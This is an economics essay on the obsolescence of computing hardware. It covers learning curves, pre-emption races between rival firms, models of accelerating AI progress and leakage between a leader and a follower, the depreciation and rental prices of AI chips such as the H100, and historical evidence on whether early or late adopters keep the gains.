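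What a manufacturer learns from one product may also be of limited use for the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over between generations for only two of seven types of memory chip. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that some but not all of a firm's experience carried over to the next generation of an aircraft. These findings weaken the case for buying a machine mainly to learn from it, as the compulsive buyer in Grenadier and Weiss's model does.

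### How much progress is learning?

Prices can follow a learning curve even if learning did not cause them to fall. Suppose the price of computing fell by 46% a year for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative output grew by 144% a year, both compounded continuously. A graph of price against cumulative output would show a 20% learning curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Sahal with noticing this in 1979, and finds that cumulative output usually follows a fairly smooth exponential. Falling prices can also cause output to grow, because people buy more.

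Lafond and colleagues used American production in the Second World War to avoid both problems. Military needs determined demand, so low prices did not cause the high output. Production also surged and then collapsed, so experience did not rise in step with time. Output of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across their data, which include costs for more than 500 products, experience and a general time trend each explained about half of the average fall in cost.

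Products vary widely around the average. "Experience" here also includes anything that tends to grow with production, such as research. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing once production slowed, which suggests that the rate of output mattered there, not the cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues report that this pattern does not hold generally in their data.

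If the same half-and-half split applied to computers, a halt in buying would reduce g from 46% to 23%, and the longest sensible commitment would rise from 26 months to 52. The wartime proportions may not apply to chips, but some mixture seems more likely than either extreme.

### Rivals who move first

A rival can also make waiting expensive. Suppose a facility would earn $30 a year forever, worth $300 at 10% interest. It costs $600 today, and the cost falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year. A firm with no rivals does best to wait 6.9 years, until the cost is $75. The first year's income is then 40% of the cost, enough to cover the 10% interest and the 30% fall in cost. The present value of this plan is $112.50.

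Suppose two firms have this opportunity and will split the $30 equally once both have built. The second firm does best to build in year 9.2, when the cost has fallen to $37.50, and its gain is worth about $45 today. If the first firm could choose its date without the risk of the other building before it, it would build in year 6.9 and gain $53. But the other firm would rather have $53 than $45, so it has a reason to build slightly sooner, and the first firm then has a reason to build sooner still. This continues until going first is worth no more than going second, which happens at year 5.3.

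| Situation | First facility | Second facility | Gain to first firm | Gain to second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm chooses its date safely | Year 6.9 | Year 9.2 | $53 | $45 |
| Either firm may go first | Year 5.3 | Year 9.2 | $45 | $45 |
| Room for only one facility | Year 2.3 | None | $0 | None |

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of pre-emption equalises the two firms' gains in this way, although the result does not extend to more than two firms. In the example, the race costs the firms $8 between them. They would do better still to build one facility in year 6.9 and share the $112.50. If there is room for only one facility, they race until the cost equals the whole value of the income, so the winner gains nothing.

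Pre-emption therefore explains why firms might build earlier than the waiting rule implies, but early builders end up richer than late ones only if the rivals are unequal in some way. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes deter its rivals altogether. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog into the lead, which fast technical progress may make easier.

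Rivalry does not always cause a race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may adopt late. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or if the market grows at close to the risk-free interest rate, the option to wait outweighs the fear of being second, and both firms adopt together at the socially best date.

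Some of what an early builder acquires does not become obsolete. A data centre needs land, a power connection and supply contracts, and if these are scarce, they may become more expensive while chips become cheaper. If the interest rate is 10% and a site's price rises by 20% a year, even an empty site returns 10 percentage points a year more than a bank deposit. A firm could secure the site now and buy the chips later. But if other buyers foresee the shortage, they will bid up the price today until they expect it to rise by only 10% a year, and the gain will go to the original landowner.

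Scarcity can protect a lead in another way. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models competition between a leading and a following bloc in advanced AI. When hardware is scarce, the leader's higher income pays for more data centres. Running more AI systems teaches the leader how to improve them, and the better systems raise its income again. The shortage slows the leader too, but may hold back the follower for longer because the follower has less income to invest. This is a theoretical possibility that depends on how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware.

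### Growth that speeds itself up

The most dramatic case for building early is that capability may speed up its own growth. A simple rule for this is

dA/dt = k × A^(1+β)

where A is capability, k is a constant and β measures the strength of the acceleration (it is unrelated to the β in the option formula). If β is zero, A grows exponentially at the rate k, however large it is. If β is above zero, the growth rate is k × A^β, which rises as A rises.

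Many technologies help improve themselves to some degree, so feedback alone does not make β positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term self-sustaining acceleration for a stricter condition, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing for training. The paper distinguishes this from the full automation of AI research, which some have treated as sufficient.

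A model in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows why automation may not be enough. AI systems do all the research, and A is their efficiency, so doubling A doubles the amount of research labour. In this model

β = λ − φ

where λ is the percentage increase in discoveries from 1% more researchers, and φ measures how much harder further improvement becomes as A rises. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.9, β is −0.2 and the growth rate declines, even though no human researcher is holding it back.

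For a case with strong acceleration, let β and k both be 1. The solution is then

A(t) = A₀ ÷ (1 − A₀t)

where A₀ is the starting level. A leader that starts at 1.1 and a follower that starts at 1.0 develop as follows.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The lead grows from 10% at the start to 83% at time 0.8, and at time 0.9 the leader is ahead by a factor of 11. Under steady exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

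The follower does not fall any further behind in time. It reaches 1.1 at time 0.09 and then repeats the leader's path exactly, always 0.09 behind. If a unit of time is ten years, that is a constant delay of about 11 months. The gap in capability widens because the leader achieves more and more in 11 months. (Accelerating progress also shortens the longest commitment worth making, since 1/g falls as g rises.)

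The formula gives the leader infinite capability at time 0.91, which nobody should take literally. Forethought argues that the result is also mathematically fragile, because AI systems improve in steps. Each successor takes time to design and train, and capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

The example changes considerably if capability improves in steps. Suppose each side completes one round of improvement every 0.1 units of time, and each round adds 0.1 × A² to its capability. The leader is then exactly one round ahead. At time 0.9 it leads by 43% instead of elevenfold, and its lead does not reach elevenfold until time 1.4. The lead still widens, but the follower has more time to respond.

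Forethought also considers it plausible that growth would settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and would later level off as it approached a ceiling. The leader's proportional advantage would stop widening in the exponential phase. If both sides faced the same ceiling, the follower would eventually catch up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the β = 1 rule to whole economies. At present, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. It could if AI and robots were able to do all cognitive and physical work, and the extra workers would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and the largest economy would pull away from the others without attacking anyone. Forethought calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not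 expect such an acceleration.

Trade makes the conditions stricter. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other 75% formed a single trading bloc, the United States would be the follower. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. The United States and its allies already have this much. Forethought suggests that the United States could reach about 70% alone if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. Because a 25% share cannot grow eightfold, the calculation multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now one to three, by eight, which gives a share of 73%.

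The leader must also be willing to accept a temporary loss. No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts every side's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share above half. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

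A successful bloc might also split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Forethought does not find this objection decisive, because a government can stop part of its country from breaking away, and a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

A lead won in this way could still be temporary, since the others would catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology. An early claim on new resources, which is pre-emption on a much larger scale, might make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that produced 90% of world output could keep that share by taking 90% of the energy available in space. Forethought leaves open whether a country could take more than its existing share.

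A single company would need much more growth. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest in nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years. Forethought calls the scenario plausible but unlikely, although it says in a later note that the scenario is somewhat more likely if AI software has already improved itself rapidly by then.

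### When improvements leak

The main objection to all of this is that others can copy the leader. Forethought finds this the hardest objection to answer, and concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

The β = 1 example shows how much leakage is too much. Let s be the share of the leader's extra progress that reaches the follower for nothing. If the leader improves by 10 units while the follower's own work yields 4, an s of 25% gives the follower another 1.5. Writing R for the leader's capability divided by the follower's, the lead widens only if

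s < 1 ÷ (R + 1)

With R at 1.1, the limit is just under 48%. The limit falls as the lead grows, so a constant leak eventually stops the lead from widening.

| Share that leaks | Leader ÷ follower at time 0.8 | At time 0.9 | Eventual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.83 | 11 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.52 | 3.7 | 9 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1 |

If a fraction s of the leader's extra progress leaks to the other side, and s is no more than half, the leader eventually holds 1 − s of the two sides' combined capability. A leader that loses a tenth of its extra progress ends up with 90%. In the basic version of Forethought's argument, the leader eventually produces more than 99% of world output. If output is proportional to capability, that outcome requires a leak of less than 1%.

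A small lead widens only if s is below β ÷ (1 + β), so the limit on leaks is tighter when acceleration is weaker. It is 50% when β is 1 and 9% when β is 0.1. Under steady exponential growth, any leak gradually closes the proportional gap.

Leaks can also make it attractive not to build at all. Suppose the follower stops its own work, saves its money and relies on a 10% leak. At time 0.9 it has a capability of 11.9, compared with 10 if it had built without a leak and about 30 if it had built with one. Building would still have helped at that point, but in the end the leader is ten times as capable as a follower that only copies and nine times as capable as one that also builds, which is a small return on the follower's spending.

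These figures assume that improvements leak instantly. Delay helps the leader a great deal. A follower that copied everything perfectly, but 0.09 units of time late, would do no better than the original follower with no leaks, and the leader would still be 11 times as capable at time 0.9. With a delay of 0.01, the leader would be about twice as capable.

A lead can survive leakage even if growth at the frontier doesn't accelerate. In Sytsma's model, better AI encourages wider use, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI. Suppose that without this feedback, leads in quality and in use would each halve in five years, a decay rate of about 14% a year. Both leads then grow if each 1% lead in quality adds more than 0.14 percentage points a year to the lead in use, and each 1% lead in use adds more than 0.14 points a year to the lead in quality. Sytsma notes that if catching up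 became easier as the gap grew, the leads would stop growing at some large size.

How fast AI developers catch up in practice has to be measured, but there are theoretical reasons to expect both more leakage and less. Forethought expects a lot of leakage by default. For example, if several American companies had advanced AI, they would compete to sell it to German manufacturers, and much of the new machinery would be built in Germany. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would hold the important secrets and human spies would have no research jobs to take.

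The answer may depend on where the progress comes from. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that rapid progress in AI software alone would concentrate power in one country or company, while progress that also needed new chips and factories would spread across many. In either case, a developer that keeps its best systems secret instead of selling them gives up revenue it could have reinvested.

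## Do AI chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve?

The largest current investment in fast-ageing equipment is in AI chips. Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, although Microsoft's figure covers its financial year to June 2027. If Epoch AI is right that chips improve 1.35-fold a year, g is about 30% and the rent an old chip earns should fall by roughly a quarter every year, but rents rose for most of 2026.

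### Useful life and loss of value

A company that buys a chip spreads the price over the chip's useful life, the years it expects to use it, and usually charges the same amount against profit each year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit in the first four years and lowers it in the next four.

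Economic life is how long an asset earns more than it costs to run, so it ends at the scrapping age. It can be far shorter than the period over which owners write the asset off in their accounts. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that Bitcoin mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, while their owners wrote them off over five years.

A chip can lose value much faster than the accounts show, even when its useful life in the accounts roughly matches how long it can cover its running costs. Suppose a chip costs $100, the rent it earns falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and its running costs stay at 13% of the starting rent. The rent covers those costs for 6.7 years, so a useful life of six years seems about right. But a buyer who wants a 10% return would pay much less for the used chip than its value in the accounts.

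| Age | Accounts, six-year life | Accounts, three-year life | What a buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $83 | $67 | $65 |
| 2 years | $67 | $33 | $40 |
| 3 years | $50 | $0 | $22 |
| 4 years | $33 | $0 | $11 |
| 5 years | $17 | $0 | $4 |

So a chip could last six years and still lose most of its value in the first two. Accountants have a method for assets that lose value fastest when new, called sum-of-years-digits, which charges 6/21 of the price in the first of six years, 5/21 in the second and so on. It would leave $71 of every $100 after one year and $29 after three, much closer to what a buyer would pay. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that nobody in the industry uses it.

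### The charge that companies write chips off too slowly

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry estimated that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he reasoned that companies write chips off over five or six years, while Nvidia, the dominant seller, releases a new design roughly every year.

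The dispute is about when companies record the cost of chips, since the total is the same either way. A company that keeps buying more chips can postpone the later fall in profit, because the extra profit on new purchases outweighs the shortfall on old ones.

Chips could improve at the same rate through one large step every two years or a smaller one every year, so yearly releases do not prove Burry's point.

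Amazon and Meta, two of the most experienced buyers of servers, revised the useful life of their equipment in opposite directions in January 2025. Feeley recounts in an essay on the dispute that Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened the life of most of its own to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. The two estimates ended up only half a year apart, and neither is near the three years that some sceptics propose.

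*AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in December 2025, makes a more detailed argument against a lifespan of five or six years. It responds to Nvidia's defence that chips past their best for training find buyers who use them to run finished models or for scientific computing. This would support resale prices only if there were enough such buyers to absorb each wave of old chips before the next arrived 12 to 18 months later. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips was a fraction of that size. Many of the buyers would also be the same companies that were trying to sell.

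The note also tested whether older chips earned good rents, and concluded that they did not. The rent of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10, and the older A100 earned $1.35. Princeton CITP took these prices to be little more than running costs. That looks wrong, because Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, most of it for space in a data centre, which leaves an owner who charges $1.35 with about 95 cents.

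### How long the chips keep working

Physical wear seems to explain little of the chips' loss of value. The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, which is about 9% of the chips a year if each interruption counts as a failed chip. But Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and that most memory errors clear after a restart.

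Replacements are much rarer. At NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Two replacements in five months is a very small sample, so the true H100 rate could be several times higher. Even 5% a year would be only a sixth of the 30% of its value that a chip could lose each year to obsolescence.

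Cloud companies have also kept old designs for a long time. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Microsoft's Azure had withdrawn the V100 a year earlier, after eight years, and both companies had dropped the K80 after about seven. These ages count from each design's launch, so a chip bought three years later and retired with the rest had served for only five or six years.

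CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a contract in 2026 for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after that design came out. Its chief executive had earlier said that one batch of H100s was immediately rented again at 95% of the old price. But the finance chief said that only a very limited share of CoreWeave's fleet was coming up for renewal, according to Tom's Hardware. A few good renewals are therefore weak evidence of what the rest of the fleet would rent for.

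### What has happened to rents

Rents are better evidence than accounting lives, because an owner cannot simply choose the rent. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two series of H100 rental prices in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One is a composite that blends prices from many clouds and marketplaces with survey data, and the other gives the middle half of the prices customers agree to for one-year contracts.

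| Period | Composite, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the midpoint of the one-year range fell from $2.98 to $1.70, or 27% a year. This was close to the 30% rate at which newer chips were improving, so the simple theory worked well for those two years. The composite fell faster, by 41% a year, but the 2023 shortage had inflated its starting price.

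Then the one-year H100 rental price rose by almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026, while Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell, its next generation of chips. Most people in the business had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. From 2023 to April 2026, the one-year price fell by an average of only 8% a year.

The composite hardly moved during the same months, perhaps partly because providers seldom change their posted prices for short rentals. When demand rises, they sell out at the posted price, as they had by February. A buyer who looked only at the composite would have concluded that rents had stopped falling, when they had actually risen.

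Later figures depend just as much on who does the measuring. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. By 28 November, the H100 was at $2.95, the H200 at $6.88, and the Blackwell chips at $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

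Feeley quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying in an October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing was still scarce. The contract prices support this, but the comparison starts from their lowest point, in October 2025. Neither SemiAnalysis series supports Elon Musk's stronger claim that H100s now rent for more than when they were new.

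Older chips also gained much less than newer ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the data firm Ornn in which rents rose 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 between January and October 2026. The H100 therefore lost 39% of its value relative to the B200 in about nine months. A Russian report of the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives rises of 111% and 54%, which would make the relative loss 27%. It also reports that H100 rents fell by about 23% in the first quarter before rising, although SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts were becoming more expensive at that time.

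If chips differed only in how much work they did, as machines do in Solow's model, a shortage would raise all their rents by the same percentage. According to Ornn's figures, the H200's rent rose by 160%, more than that of the H100, which has the same processor design but less memory. Customers seem to have moved towards work that needs more memory, which made the H100 more obsolete even though its rent also rose that year.

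### Demand, software and scarcity

SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery in rents to demand from AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, and from tools that generate images and video. Supply also weakened as memory prices rose several-fold, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps customers find chips to rent, so it has some stake in an active market, but the contract prices are consistent with its account.

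Higher server prices also affect g, because g measures what a dollar buys. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that B200s are worth 158% of their original price, according to the data firm Silicon Data. Someone who waited for a B200 to get cheaper had to pay more for the same chip and missed a year of rental income. Nvidia was still improving its chips, but for a time this did not make computing cheaper for buyers.

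Another explanation is that software makes old chips more productive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the cycle people took to be four years is probably eight or more, partly because software keeps improving throughout a chip's life. Microsoft's Satya Nadella makes a similar argument. This kind of disembodied progress certainly exists. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports Nadella's claim that better engineering raised the throughput of Microsoft's Copilot workloads by more than 50% in one quarter.

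But software that doubles what every chip can do also doubles the supply of computing, so an H100 earns more only if the price of a unit of work falls by less than half. That is plausible while demand is growing quickly. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process, is growing six- to tenfold a year. Bitcoin mining has no such growth in demand. The network pays out much the same number of coins however much computing miners supply, so more efficient machines mostly take income from older ones.

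### How a power shortage can cut both ways

Data centres are short of electricity as well as chips, and whether the power shortage helps an old chip keep its value depends on the building. According to Tom's Hardware, many A100s are safe from replacement because older halls cannot power or cool a rack of the latest Blackwell chips, which draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Those halls can supply about 20 kilowatts to a rack, which is enough for the DGX A100, an air-cooled server that holds eight A100s and draws 6.5 kilowatts. Unless the owner rebuilds the hall, removing an old A100 would leave its space empty, so it is worth running as long as it earns more than about 40 cents an hour.

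If a data hall could hold either A100s or new equipment, the owner has to compare what each would earn per kilowatt. At a rent of $1.30, an A100 earns about $1.11 an hour per kilowatt after running costs. Huang says that a gigawatt of new capacity costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year, which is $4.57 an hour per kilowatt. A user cost of 45 cents a year per dollar invested takes $2.57 of that. That leaves $2.00, less some running costs, so the owner should replace the A100s.

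These are the seller's figures, and they reflect the high rents of 2026. They imply that a buyer would keep the A100s in place if they expected chips to improve so fast that new ones had to earn more than about 60 cents per dollar. For given rents, faster expected progress can keep an old chip in service longer because it makes the replacement a worse purchase.

Princeton CITP had expected Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomic wherever power was short, because an index rated the new chips about 25 times as efficient. In late November 2026, a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, rented for 3.2 times as much as an H100. Customers evidently got far less than 25 times the value from it, at least for the work they were doing.

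The mismatch between halls and racks suggests that buildings can become obsolete too. ServerNews reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lengthened the useful life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25. A hall that cannot power new chips may last 25 years, but it could earn very little once its old chips are gone.

### Meta's fleet and what working chips prove

Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, wanted to see how much an outsider could learn about a company's chips. He used public data to estimate Meta's chip fleet and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it does not rent out computing, which makes its figures easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has.

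Even a perfect list of Meta's chips and their ages would leave many questions unanswered. Rajgopal stresses that old chips still working does not show that the accounts are right or that the investment is worthwhile. He asks whether Meta depreciates its chips too slowly, whether it is spending enough to keep its competitive position, and whether the chips earn more than the cost of the capital invested in them. A company could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. For example, it might correctly depreciate a chip over six years but earn only 3% a year on it when its investors could get 10% elsewhere.

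He also separates several ways of valuing a chip that people in the dispute tend to confuse. Zeoli's figures for an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, show how much the resulting values can differ. Zeoli expects the chip to earn about $12,000 after running costs in each of its last three years.

| Way of valuing the chip after three years | Value |
|---|---|
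| Price paid, less depreciation over a six-year life | $20,000 |
| Cost of buying the same capability new, if g is 30% | $16,000 |
| Earnings of the next three years, discounted at 10% | $31,000 |

The accounts overvalue the chip relative to its replacement cost, as Burry would expect, but undervalue it relative to its future earnings. If anyone could buy new chips and plug them in at once, owners would add capacity until rents fell, and the values based on replacement cost and future earnings could not stay so far apart. Most of the gap therefore comes from scarcity, or from new chips that cost more than the 30% rate implies. Rajgopal adds the resale price as a check, but warns that the used market is thin and that equipment few others need can resell for far less than it is worth to its owner.

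Buying an H100 in 2023 was a good decision even for someone who foresaw two years of steep decline in rents, provided that they could find customers and keep overheads low. At the spot rents that Zeoli uses, a chip that was busy 70% of the time earned $32,500 in its first year, or 81 cents per dollar of its price. A chip running all the time on one-year contracts at the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's ranges would have earned about 56 cents. Both figures exceed the 45 cents or so that a buyer needed if they expected rents to fall by 30% a year. Over three years, successive contracts would have brought in about $50,000, enough to cover the price and 10% interest before contract prices recovered.

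That result may not hold for the chips companies are buying now, which make up most of the fleet. Zeoli calculates that if the number of chips grows by 50% a year and each lasts six years, 61% of them are no more than two years old. Few are old enough yet for a 5.5-year life to matter.

Growth also improves reported profit. Zeoli finds that, under equal yearly charges, depreciation takes 31% of the cash that such a fleet generates, compared with 40% for a fleet that has stopped growing. When a company stops expanding, its margins as a share of that cash could therefore fall by about nine percentage points, even if its chips last as long as it promised.

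### What a glut would reveal

During a shortage, customers will use nearly every working chip, so old chips could be in heavy use even if they were becoming obsolete quickly. In a glut, customers could choose freely between old and new chips, and owners would switch off those that no longer covered their running costs. The age at which they did so would directly measure the chips' economic life.

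*Spitting chips* expects supply growth to catch up with demand growth around 2028, after which rents for older chips would fall towards their running costs, though it describes its figures for 2027 and 2028 as only directional. Huang's numbers allow a rough guess at how far rents could fall before new capacity stopped paying for itself. At 80 cents of revenue per dollar of cost, rents could fall by about 44% and still leave the 45 cents that a buyer needs. An H100 would then earn about $1.66 an hour, close to its price in October 2025, and an A100 about 73 cents. Both would still be worth running, but if rents kept falling by 30% a year, the A100 would stop covering its running costs after about two years and the H100 after nearly five.

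A glut could push rents lower than that, because companies will keep running chips they already own as long as the rent exceeds running costs. Rajgopal explains that under American accounting rules, a company must write down equipment if the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to generate is less than the equipment's book value. The three-year-old H100 in the table would reach that point at a rent of about $1.49, if it was busy 70% of the time. Some one-year contracts were already below this in October 2025. However, the rule usually applies to whole groups of assets, so profitable new chips could hide the losses on old ones.

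Long leases hint at what sellers expect. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October 2026 a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease. Another quote, for one year, was 87,000. If both sides had expected rents to fall by 30% a year, the five-year price should have been about 37% lower than the one-year price. It was 3.4% lower, which implies an expected fall of only about 2% a year. But the five-year figure is an asking price that nobody had yet accepted, and American export controls restrict the supply of such chips in China, so it may reflect a seller's hopes more than a forecast.

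Falling rents would also need careful interpretation, since overbuilding could cause them without any technical advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* already lists uncertain demand and short reinvestment cycles among the medium-term risks of the boom. Purchases of new chips would help distinguish the causes, because companies would keep buying them if old chips were losing customers to better-value new ones, but would stop until demand caught up if there were too many chips.

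## Do early investors or later entrants keep the gains?

A firm with outdated equipment may still have the customers, staff and money to buy the next generation, or it may cling to its old methods and lose its market to a newcomer. There are decades of evidence on which of these happens with earlier technologies, but only a few years of evidence for frontier AI models.

### Computers and the stock market

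The value of the American stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed near that level for ten years, and then climbed to 132% in 1996. Jovanovic (2000) reports these figures in *Technology and the Stock Market*, a summary of his research with several co-authors, and attributes the long slump to computers.

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) sets out the explanation, and *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) compares it with the evidence. By late 1972 Intel had developed its second computer chip, so investors could see that computing might soon become much cheaper. They could also guess that large companies would be slow to use it, because their equipment and staff suited older methods. Shares in those companies fell at once. The firms that would eventually gain were still private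 or did not yet exist, so no other shares rose to offset the fall. Microsoft, for example, did not sell shares to the public until 1986.

The argument depends on three assumptions, stated in an earlier version (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000): that investors foresaw the change by early 1973, that established firms resisted it, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to make many of them efficient before the mid-1980s. If takeovers had worked perfectly, a buyer could have reorganised a backward firm quickly and saved much of its value.

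Firms already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the stock market's rise between 1981 and 1996, so someone who bought every listed share in 1968 and never added newer firms would have missed most of the gains. *Macrodynamic and Financial Effects of a Large-Scale Technology Change* (Gershun, 2004) describes a graph by Hobijn and Jovanovic in which the value of the established firms, relative to GDP, fell by more than half around 1974 and never recovered. The value of the whole market tripled relative to GDP over the same period.

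The pattern of losses gives the explanation some support. Shares fell furthest in the sectors that used information technology most. Sectors that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, even though the oil crisis began in 1973. Shares in small companies also outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large companies, by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Large companies had caught up again by 1990, after a wave of hostile takeovers, and by then they included younger firms such as Microsoft.

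In *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, Peralta-Alva (2005) found that computers alone could not have caused the stock market crash of the 1970s. In the paper's model, existing capital sells for less than its replacement cost only when nobody wants to buy more of it. News of a better technology some years away does not push the price that low, because firms still want more of the old capital while they wait. The technology's arrival can halve share prices, but only if investment doubles and the economy booms, and in the 1970s the economy stagnated. When the model also includes a slowdown in the productivity of older methods, the two causes together explain a 20% fall, but the actual fall was 50%.

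Oil prices may explain some of the rest. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2004), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, argue that expensive oil led firms to adopt energy-saving machines, which made the old ones obsolete. This would still be obsolescence, but triggered by a price change rather than an invention. According to Peralta-Alva, it can account for more than half of the fall.

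The established firms also did better when their value was measured against their own sales than against GDP. Peralta-Alva reports that the value of firms listed before 1972 began to recover relative to their sales from about 1986. If it did not also recover relative to GDP, their sales must have shrunk as a share of the economy. This reconciliation is rough because the two comparisons cover slightly different groups of firms. It suggests that investors came to think well of the old firms' remaining business, even though it was a smaller share of the economy.

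Older companies' share of the market's value fell slowly, even during a technological revolution. Companies that joined the market before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. A group of firms loses half its share in about 31 years at the first rate and about 20 years at the second. Computers sped up the old firms' decline, but the firms still had decades to earn money and reinvest it.

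These figures compare values rather than returns. A newly listed firm adds its entire value to the market on the day it joins, including whatever its founders and backers had already put in, so the newcomers' large share of the boom does not show that a dollar invested in them earned more than a dollar invested in the old firms. The totals also leave out private companies that failed before listing, which weakens the comparison further.

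### Pioneers and the firms that followed

The firms that lost out to computers had invested early in the old technology and were late to the new one. Among firms that adopt a new technology, those that move first may do worse than those that follow. Stock market values are weak evidence for this. Electricity and the internal combustion engine spread commercially from about 1890, but the most valuable group of firms from that era joined the market in the 1920s, when about half of American households had electricity. By 1998 this group was worth nearly $1.5 trillion, far more than the firms that joined in any other decade before the 1960s. Many had sold products for newly electrified homes and factories, and would have done poorly in 1890.

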